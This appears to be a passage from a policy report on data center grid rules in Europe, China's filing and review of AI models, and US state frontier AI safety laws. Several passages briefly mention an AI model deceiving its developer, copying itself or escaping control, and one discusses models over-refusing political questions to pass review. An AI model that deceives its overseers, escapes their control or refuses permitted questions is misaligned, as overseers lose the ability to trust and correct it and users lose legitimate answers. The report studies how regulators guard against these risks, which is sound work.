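Most European data centers are private projects outside the gigafactory program, and electricity is often the scarce resource for them. Ireland courted American technology companies for decades, and a 2018 government statement welcomed data centers as part of its economic strategy. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity use rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 14 percent in 2021, according to the national statistics office.

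In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to judge each data center's application to connect by whether the area was short of capacity, whether the data center could generate or store its own power, and whether it could cut its demand when the grid was under strain. The regulator had considered a moratorium and decided against one. The effect in the Dublin area was nearly the same as a moratorium, because the transmission operator, EirGrid, did not expect to connect more data centers there before 2028.

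Demand kept growing despite the restriction. Data centers used about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 and 7 in 2024, when they accounted for 22 percent of the country's electricity use. The restriction applied to new connections, so companies with earlier contracts could keep filling their buildings, which delayed its effect by years. Some developers also sought gas connections to generate their own power, which relieves the grid but produces emissions, as xAI's turbines did in Memphis.

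The regulator replaced the 2021 policy in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand. After a transition of up to six years, it must also cover 80 percent of its annual use with additional renewable electricity from Ireland, and it has to report on this every year. A 100-megawatt campus running constantly would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of this renewable electricity a year, the output of roughly 270 megawatts of onshore wind turbines.

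Ireland's regulator ended up with more information and leverage than it had in 2021 because grid capacity in Dublin was scarce, and companies that wanted to connect there had no other grid to use. Competition contributed to the scarcity, since Ireland had welcomed more data centers than the Dublin grid could serve. Local councils fared worse. When South Dublin's councillors voted in 2022 to bar new data centers from their development plan, the national government overruled them.

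*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2030 Ireland's power system will be under the most strain of any place modeled, with data center demand approaching half of generating capacity. It projects demand of more than 15 terawatt-hours, over twice the 2024 figure. This projection looks high for a country with such strict connection rules, and the model mostly extrapolates each company's growth rate.

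### The Netherlands and France

Dutch restrictions started in July 2019, when the municipalities of Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers for a year, citing pressure on land and the grid. They then allowed limited growth in designated areas. The national government intervened after the small town of Zeewolde approved a 166-hectare Meta campus in December 2021. In February 2022 the housing and planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, suspended permission for new hyperscale data centers, meaning those larger than 10 hectares and with at least 70 megawatts of grid capacity. Permanent rules followed in 2024, with exceptions for parts of two municipalities in the north that already had such centers.

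The Dutch rule is easy to check because it depends on area and megawatts, but a developer can avoid it by building on nine hectares or putting several smaller centers near each other. The rule also moved authority from towns to the national government. Zeewolde's council could legally have refused Meta but approved a project of national importance for its own reasons, so in this case the national government protected people outside the town from a local decision.

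At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment, and the government offered developers 35 sites where it had already looked into land and power. The state-owned utility EDF offered some of its land, and the transmission operator, RTE, set up a fast track for very large grid connections. In a 2024 bill, the government had also proposed letting the state designate large data centers as projects of major national interest, which would give national officials more control over local planning.

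France was openly competing for investment, but it also had surplus electricity to offer. It exported a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twelve times what Ireland's data centers used. Preparing sites in advance can improve oversight, because officials learn about the grid and the land before a company presses them for an answer. The risk is that a government promises a date before the environmental review, since a finding against a site it has advertised would then embarrass it. As in the United States, announced investment is a poor measure of how much gets built.

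### Whether restrictions moved projects

In March 2022, Meta paused its data center project in Zeewolde, the Netherlands, after opponents won the town's election, and announced a data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain. It dropped the Zeewolde project that summer. Companies spend years choosing sites, so Meta had probably selected the Spanish one before it gave up on the Dutch one, and the timing alone does not show that opposition in Zeewolde sent the investment to Spain.

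Irish developers denied a grid connection in Dublin could likewise look to other cities, and investment grew in Madrid, Milan and Paris. But those cities also had their own customers, and France had spare power. Researchers would have to follow individual refused applications, as with refusals by American counties, to tell how much of the growth was displaced from Dublin. The EU's single market makes displacement easier because a company can serve Irish customers from Spain without another license. Moving a project to a country with a stronger grid reduces the loss, though weaker environmental inspection there would increase it.

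### Reporting energy and water use

Better data would help every country bargain, and EU law now requires it. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report its energy and water use, its share of renewable energy and how much waste heat it reuses. The reports go into a European database. They were first due in September 2024 and are now due each May.

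Little more than a third of the data centers covered had reported in the first round, according to the Commission's first assessment in 2025, with wide differences between countries. The timing of national laws explains this better than competition does. Governments had until October 2025 to write the directive into national law, so many countries could not yet fine companies that ignored the first deadline.

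Confidentiality is the larger weakness. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country, but both it and national authorities must keep figures for individual sites secret. The directive separately requires operators to publish information, with an exception for business secrets. Regulators can therefore compare a new project with similar ones, but residents of a dry region may not be able to learn how much water a nearby data center uses. Unlike American nondisclosure agreements, these confidentiality rules apply in every member state, so no country has to offer secrecy to win a project. Countries can still impose stricter requirements. Germany's 2023 efficiency law, for example, set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts and added limits on wasted energy.

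### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Its main instrument is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which it announced in an action plan in April 2025. Under that plan, projects that meet requirements for resource efficiency and innovation would go through a simpler permitting process.

A common EU fast track would make speed less useful as a bargaining tool, since France could no longer offer much faster approval than Italy or Poland. It would also make fast approval conditional on efficiency, which national governments competing on their own have little reason to do. But an EU deadline wouldn't provide more planners, so an authority with few engineers would have to review the same project in less time. If the law treated silence as approval, projects still in the backlog at the deadline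 would be approved without a completed review. The efficiency condition would also have little effect without inspectors to check the figures that operators report.

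## Review of AI models by Chinese provinces and cities

Chinese local governments help review AI models as well as build the computers that run them. Before a company in Guangzhou can open its own chatbot to the public, the provincial internet regulator tests the model, and then the national regulator in Beijing decides whether to approve it. Local officials also want AI companies to stay and grow, and some cities and districts pay a company when its model passes review.

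### How a company files a model

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot, the company needs a security assessment and a filing. Guangzhou's industry bureau explains the procedure in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants:

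1. The company gets the filing form from the provincial cyberspace office.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents, including a security assessment report, the privacy policy, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the regulator test accounts of two kinds, with and without its extra content filters.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own security test. If the model fails, the company changes it and submits it again.
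5. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and does a technical evaluation. A model that passes gets a filing number. If it fails, the company has to go through the filing again.

The unfiltered account is a sensible requirement, because a keyword filter can hide what a model would otherwise say.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the review is a registration or a license. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, found that regulators could send a model back for several rounds of changes and keep it offline until they were satisfied. The review therefore works as a license, though it isn't called one.

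The test follows a national document from 2024, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated into English. The document names more than 30 risks. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering them, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor. In a random sample of 1,000 test questions, at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of those it should not. Without the 5 percent limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything that touched on politics.

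A province can't lower these percentages, but it has some discretion because someone has to judge whether an answer is acceptable, and the company writes its own set of questions.

### The simpler route

A company that builds a service on somebody else's filed model, usually by connecting to it over the internet, only has to register with the local cyberspace office and doesn't submit a security assessment report. Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company's AI been filed?") that companies adding a model to their customer service or marketing often give too little thought to whether they need to do anything before launch.

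The national totals in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| End of | Services filed | Services registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
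| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are growing much faster than other approvals. They made up 68 of 188 new approvals (36 percent) in May and June 2026, and 224 of 357 (63 percent) in September and October. The CAC therefore no longer makes the final decision on most new services, although it did review the models they are built on. A registered service can still behave differently from its base model, because its developer adds instructions and documents. If local leniency became a problem, it would probably start with registered services.

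Other changes in 2025 and 2026 came from the national government. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. In November 2025, a formal national standard with much the same structure replaced the 2024 test document. Separate rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. The CAC now also counts filings for models that run on a phone, and its latest notice lists three new phone services and one companion service.

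Only one service changed its filing details in September and October, according to the same notice. That is low given that there are over 1,200 filed services and new model versions come out every few months. Either most updates don't trigger a new filing or the CAC counts only certain kinds of change.

### Where the filings are

Provincial offices announce their own totals, and newspapers and city governments treat them as rankings.

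| Place | Services filed | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 325 | October 28 |
| Guangdong | 195 | September |
| Guangdong | 266 | November 24 |
| Shanghai | more than 200 | October 23 |
| Zhejiang | 90 | midyear |

The Beijing figure is from Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong's earlier count is from Yangcheng Evening News' *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型"加速度"* (2026), and its later count is from Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). TMTPost's *上海累计超过200款大模型完成备案* (2026) attributes Shanghai's figure to a Shanghai official. Zhejiang's figure is the least reliable because it comes from a machine-written article, JRJ's *浙江推进AI重大项目，核心产业营收增23.6%，备案大模型达90个* (2026).

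Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai together had at least 58 percent of the country's filings at the end of October, and Beijing alone had 26 percent. The combined share is a minimum because Guangdong's count is from September. Adding Zhejiang raises it to 65 percent. The other 27 provincial-level regions had at most 435 filings, or about 16 each on average. Within Guangdong, Guangzhou had 94 of the province's 164 filings at the end of June (Li, 2026, *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型*).

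Most of this probably reflects where AI companies already were. Beijing has long had the country's largest group of AI laboratories, and Zhejiang is home to DeepSeek and to Alibaba's Qwen models. But the numbers have also become advertising. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) promotes the city's lead to English-language readers, and Zou (2026) put Guangdong's second place in the headline, *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二*.

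### Paid to file

Several local governments reward companies for completing a filing:

- Chongqing pays 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company's first filing with the CAC, under *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业"满天星"行动计划若干政策* (2025), a software policy that the city's economic commission issued with four other departments.
- Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 1 million yuan. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, reprinted the district's rules, which also offer a rent subsidy of up to 800,000 yuan a year when a company with a filed model opens a new subsidiary there.
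- Zhuhai, also in Guangdong, proposed a larger compute voucher for companies that have filed. Under the draft, *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025), the city's share of their computing bill would rise from 50 to 60 percent, up to 10 million yuan a year.

Zhuhai's offer could be worth more than a cash bonus. With the filing, a company that spends 16.7 million yuan a year on computing would receive 10 million yuan instead of 8.3 million, or about 1.7 million more each year.

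Wuhan's East Lake development zone supports first filings too. Its policy, which ijiwei reprinted, relies on the exception for scientific progress in the fair competition regulations.

The city of Beijing indirectly rewards developers for filing their models. Under *模型券奖励政策申报说明*, the city's 2024 guide to its model vouchers, companies and hospitals could get back up to half of what they spent on another company's model, but only if that model had a CAC filing. This strengthens oversight because a developer that skips the review loses subsidized customers.

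A cash bonus also gives companies a reason to submit to review instead of launching quietly, but it can attract filings that do little for safety. More than 90 percent of Guangdong's filed models are for particular industries, according to the Nandu Big Data Research Institute's *场景够密，服务够近！备案大模型企业何以扎根广东* (2026). One helps shipyard engineers with technical documents and another manages buildings. The Interim Measures exempt organizations that don't offer their AI to the public, so some of these companies may not have needed a filing. They may have filed for the bonus or the certificate, although Bit Wise heard that regulators sometimes expect a filing for business products as well. Either way, the reviewers spend time on models unlikely to cause much harm.

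### When the reviewer is also the host

The agency that pays the bonus usually isn't the one that reviews the model. In Chongqing, the economic commission is responsible for the payment, and the cyberspace office isn't among the departments that issued the policy, though both answer to the same city leadership.

Testing models and recruiting companies overlap more in Shanghai. The city's cyberspace office, which tests models for the city, was one of five bodies that issued *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), a plan to build a world-class AI industry that promises to bring in strong companies and reward major achievements. In Guangdong, Li reported that the provincial cyberspace office hosted a launch event in July 2026 at which 32 companies collected their filing certificates.

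Guangdong has also set up a joint laboratory for generative AI safety, which opened in September 2025 and works with the cyberspace office. Nanfang Plus' *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026) reports that the laboratory has a locally run testing system and about a million test questions. Companies use them to check their own models, and the system is also used to verify filings and inspect services after launch. The laboratory also aims to reduce local companies' compliance costs.

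Guangdong is the best evidence in China that rivalry between places can add to oversight capacity. It wants to offer the best AI safety services in the country, and it has built technical expertise that most provinces probably lack. The risk is that companies practice on the same questions that the province later uses to verify the filing, in which case a pass shows less about how the model will behave with real users. A million questions are hard to memorize, though, and the CAC does its own evaluation afterwards.

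### Help or a weaker review

Beijing introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Guangdong's filings also sped up after the laboratory opened. Applicants may be better prepared, since those with complete documents and a model that has already passed a practice test need fewer rounds of review. Reviewers may also have stopped asking hard questions, and it is impossible to tell from filing times alone which explanation is right.

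The number of review rounds per model, each province's refusal rate, and the share of its filed services that later broke the rules would all help, but none of these figures seems to be public. The government publishes only successful filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Beijing appears to be the only province to have announced an average filing time. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, gives a national range of three to six months, but it has some reason to make the process sound slow.

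There is also no good evidence that some provinces are stricter than others. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that the offices only forwarded documents to the CAC. Each account may be accurate for some provinces, but Bit Wise calls this speculation.

There is also no documented case of a company choosing a province for an easy review. At the laboratory's event in October 2026, companies told Nandu that they stayed in Guangdong for its factories, supply chains and nearby support. A manager at the robot maker UBTech said the province had turned filing from a regulatory procedure into a public service. The companies were guests at an event celebrating their certificates, so they were unlikely to complain, but none described the review as lenient.

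The second review in Beijing gives provinces little reason to compete by being lenient. If a provincial office passes a bad model, the CAC can reject it, and the company has to start again. The province would save local companies time by helping them fix the model first. This only works if the CAC reviews models carefully, and by 2024 it was already struggling with the number of filings, according to a lawyer whom Bit Wise interviewed. That August, the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce costs for companies. Some of the later speed therefore comes from national policy rather than from competition between provinces.

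Registration has no such second review. A registered service is available across the country, so most of the people harmed by a careless local decision would live elsewhere. By October 20, Guangdong had 108 registrations, according to National Business Daily's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). A month later, Yicai reported a single announcement of 106 new registrations in Beijing. A batch that large deserves some scrutiny, but its size alone doesn't show that Beijing checked the services badly.

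The CAC also acts against services after launch. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is about 14 times the number of services that had completed a filing by June, so many products clearly either never went through the review or broke the rules despite it.

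### Mostly a review of content

The test document mainly covers risks in what a model says. Some, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar anywhere, while others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. All of Bit Wise's sources expected the regulators' own tests to focus mainly on content.

The 2024 document also tells companies to pay close attention to more extreme, long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the possibility that someone will use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test for these abilities and no level at which a company would have to stop, so a model could meet every percentage requirement in the document and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

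A company files for review only when it wants to offer a service to the public, so it can train a frontier model and use it internally for months without telling either regulator. The rules also don't cover models offered only to overseas customers.

Unlike many governments, regulators in China already have access to a model before its public launch and the power to keep it offline. Bit Wise suggests that this procedure could become a strong tool against frontier risks. The CAC would need to add tests for dangerous abilities, and provincial offices would need people who can run them. According to Nanfang Plus, Guangdong's laboratory plans to assess AI agents between 2026 and 2028, which may give the province a head start. Requiring companies to report models before they offer them to the public would probably take new national rules. In July 2026 the NDRC said it would speed up work on an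 AI law.

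## US state AI safety laws and the threat of companies leaving

California, New York and Illinois now require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. China also requires companies to get a regulator's approval before they open a chatbot to the public, but no American state does. Companies and some governors have warned that regulating AI drives investment elsewhere. States have kept tax exemptions for data centers in response to the same warning, but it has less force against safety laws, because a company that moves its servers still has the same duties for its model.

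### What a company escapes by moving

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include no condition on where the company or its chips are located. New York's RAISE Act applies when a company develops, deploys or runs a frontier model at least partly in the state, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The act therefore covers a model trained in Memphis once a customer in Brooklyn can use it.

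The Constitution limits how far a state can regulate activity outside its borders, but the limit is fairly loose. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all of that pork comes from elsewhere. New York's clause spells out the connection to the state, which may help the RAISE Act survive a similar challenge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

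What a company gains by leaving depends on what it moves:

- Moving the data center changes nothing under either law, since the duties fall on the developer and not on the building's owner.
- Moving the headquarters changes almost nothing as long as the company keeps selling in the state. The state loses jobs and income tax, but the company still has to file its reports.
- Moving the safety staff might put them beyond SB 53's whistleblower protections, because state labor law mainly protects people who work in the state.
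- Giving up the state's customers would end most of the duties, at a high price. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

Moving its headquarters would therefore let a company punish the state but not avoid the law. The threat can still frighten a governor, because the move would reduce the state's tax revenue.

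### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have forbidden them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

One part of SB 1047 would have applied to data centers. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records, and be able to shut down that customer's computing. This would have shown who was training what, which a grid application doesn't. Companies could also have avoided this duty more easily than the bill's others, by renting chips in another state such as Nevada.

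OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Wiener answered that it applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Anthropic had its own criticisms of the bill, but its head, Dario Amodei, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theater and negotiating leverage.

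Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by cost and size instead of by how people used them. He had earlier expressed concern about a "chilling effect" on the industry. Concern for competitiveness probably contributed to the veto, though Newsom didn't say he expected companies to leave.

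Governor Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, a draft required outside audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved companies' assessments of models they use internally from public reports to confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

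When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he said it would protect communities while "ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive". Anthropic had endorsed the bill. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

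California requires all frontier developers to publish a short report when they release a new model. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This gives California some information about unreleased models that Chinese regulators don't get.

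### New York moves toward California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. It also covered distilled models (those trained on a larger model's output) that cost over $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. She complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

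| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | Yearly | None |
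| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office |

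New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul praised "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". National Law Review connects that description with the states' shared revenue threshold.

New York's law clearly lost strength, but it is less clear that rivalry with California was the reason. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audit requirement disappeared during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Lobbyists can win concessions without a credible threat that companies will leave. But once California had passed a weaker law, they could ask New York for the same terms, and Hochul could present the weakening as harmonization.

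Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the California and New York laws while restoring the independent audit. The audits start in 2028, and the penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI joined the lobbying against the bill, according to NYU Stern. New York had weakened its requirements to match California's law, but half a year later Illinois used that law as the base for a stricter one. A company already writing a framework for California has little reason to leave Illinois over an audit of the same document.

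### The offices behind the laws

Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the law. Both offices must publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but the law does not charge developers a fee or require either office to hire AI specialists. The state will therefore depend on its ordinary budget for the expertise to judge technical reports, such as one on a model that deceives its developer.

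New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long regulated banks and insurers and can write detailed rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay assessments that cover its costs, according to BillTrack50. The year's reforms of data center subsidies included no such fee. The assessments protect the office's budget when state finances are weak, but it may still struggle to hire experts at government salaries.

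Neither state can stop a release under these laws, and the fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the fuller duties, one that earns $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computation. The current laws rely more on publicity, whistleblowers and the risk that a false statement will hurt a company in a later lawsuit.

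### Whether anyone left

There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving out of a state to escape one of these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that X and SpaceX would move from California to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and students' gender identity, and a month later he endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

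In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over a different kind of oversight, Attorney General Rob Bonta's review of the company's plan to restructure its nonprofit. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. When Bonta allowed the restructuring that October, he announced that the company had committed to stay in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told Bonta that the company would not "threaten to leave if sued".

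A law could do harm even if existing companies stay, because founders might start the next laboratory in Texas and nobody would record that as a departure. But SB 53's heavier duties apply only after a company has $500 million in revenue, and by then moving wouldn't spare it those duties.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. It would have required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses would also have had to assess the systems' effects. The act would have applied to employers, banks and hospitals throughout the state, whereas the frontier laws bind a few rich companies.

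Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law in May 2024, but he expressed concern for "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements across our state" and asked for a national approach in place of state rules. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department then sued, and on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as saying that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

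Fear of losing business was a factor in Colorado from the day Governor Polis signed the state's first AI law. The federal lawsuit added pressure unrelated to competition with other states, and many local businesses found the law hard to comply with. The record doesn't show which of these mattered most. The data analysis company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026 but gave no reason. The original act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado, so a company in Miami selling a hiring system to a Denver hospital would still have had to comply.

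Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, made the competitive argument more openly. He vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, saying it would harm job creation and "the attraction of new business investment". Virginia, which has the most data centers in the world, thus gave up a proposed power to regulate AI in order to attract companies. But the bill's duties didn't depend on where a company kept its servers, so the veto did little to help the state compete for data centers.

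### Promising not to regulate

Some states advertise their restraint in regulation. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

Ordinarily a court upholds a business regulation if the government had any rational reason for it. Under Montana's test, the government has to prove more:

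1. The interest must be of the highest order, such as protecting the public from fraud.
2. The restriction must be necessary to serve that interest, so a plausible benefit isn't enough.
3. It must restrict no more computing than it has to.

If a Montana agency required a license to train any model above 10²⁶ operations, it would have to show why reports or inspections couldn't achieve the same thing, probably before any accident had occurred. A duty to publish a safety framework might not trigger the act's test, because a company that publishes a document can still use its computers as it likes. The act also lists nuisances from physical data centers among the compelling interests, so a county could justify restrictions on data center noise more easily than an agency could justify restrictions on a model it was worried about.

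The act binds cities and agencies more than it binds the legislature that passed it, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law or write an exception to it. New Hampshire legislators therefore proposed a constitutional amendment, which would also bind their successors. Ohio legislators introduced a version of the act, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislatures, offers a model bill.

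These laws come closer than anything in California to a state deliberately giving up authority. But Montana had no frontier developer to oversee and few specialists who could oversee one. It can mostly protect companies only from its own regulation, since a company that trains a model there still has to obey New York's law if it sells in New York.

Utah and Texas offer sandboxes, in which the state suspends certain rules for a particular company. Under Utah's 2024 law, a company applies to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and must show that it has the money and expertise to run a test and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once. It can reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation, and it can limit how many people use the product.

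One Utah agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone. The state temporarily gives up some authority and learns how often the system makes mistakes, which is closer to Justice Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories than most state policy is. Whether other states learn from this depends on Utah publishing unfavorable results as readily as good ones.

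Texas's sandbox, created by a law in force since January 2026, allows tests of up to 36 months. Participants report to the state every quarter, and the Attorney General can't punish them for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The state can't waive the law's own bans, which include AI built to encourage self-harm. Neither state's sandbox sets a standard that future regulation must meet, as Montana's act does. A legislature can pass a stricter rule at any time, and the agency then decides whether to waive it for a participant.

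### Washington against the states

Congress has tried more than once to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order whose text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, money and proposals to Congress:

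- The Attorney General had to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws, for example as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that passed conflicting laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them.
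- White House advisers had to draft a law that would pre-empt conflicting state rules.

The draft order criticized both California's frontier law and Colorado's law, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The signed version names only Colorado's.

The order bars the advisers from proposing that Congress pre-empt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". A county's moratorium on data centers or a state's rule on their water use is therefore mostly outside the proposed pre-emption, while a rule about the AI models they run is within it. This protection applies only to the proposal to Congress, not to the task force or the funding conditions. The exception for permitting reforms could also cover a federal deadline that forces counties to decide faster.

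The federal threat to funding affected state legislation before the government carried it out. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline to name the onerous laws. In Utah, the White House openly opposed a Republican legislator's bill on frontier safety plans, which then failed. Both states lost a chance to gain authority because of federal pressure, though no company had offered to move in or threatened to leave.

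In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Lawfare notes that the proposal would threaten SB 53's safety frameworks more than its incident reports, because the reports concern models already in use. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

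### The bills in Congress

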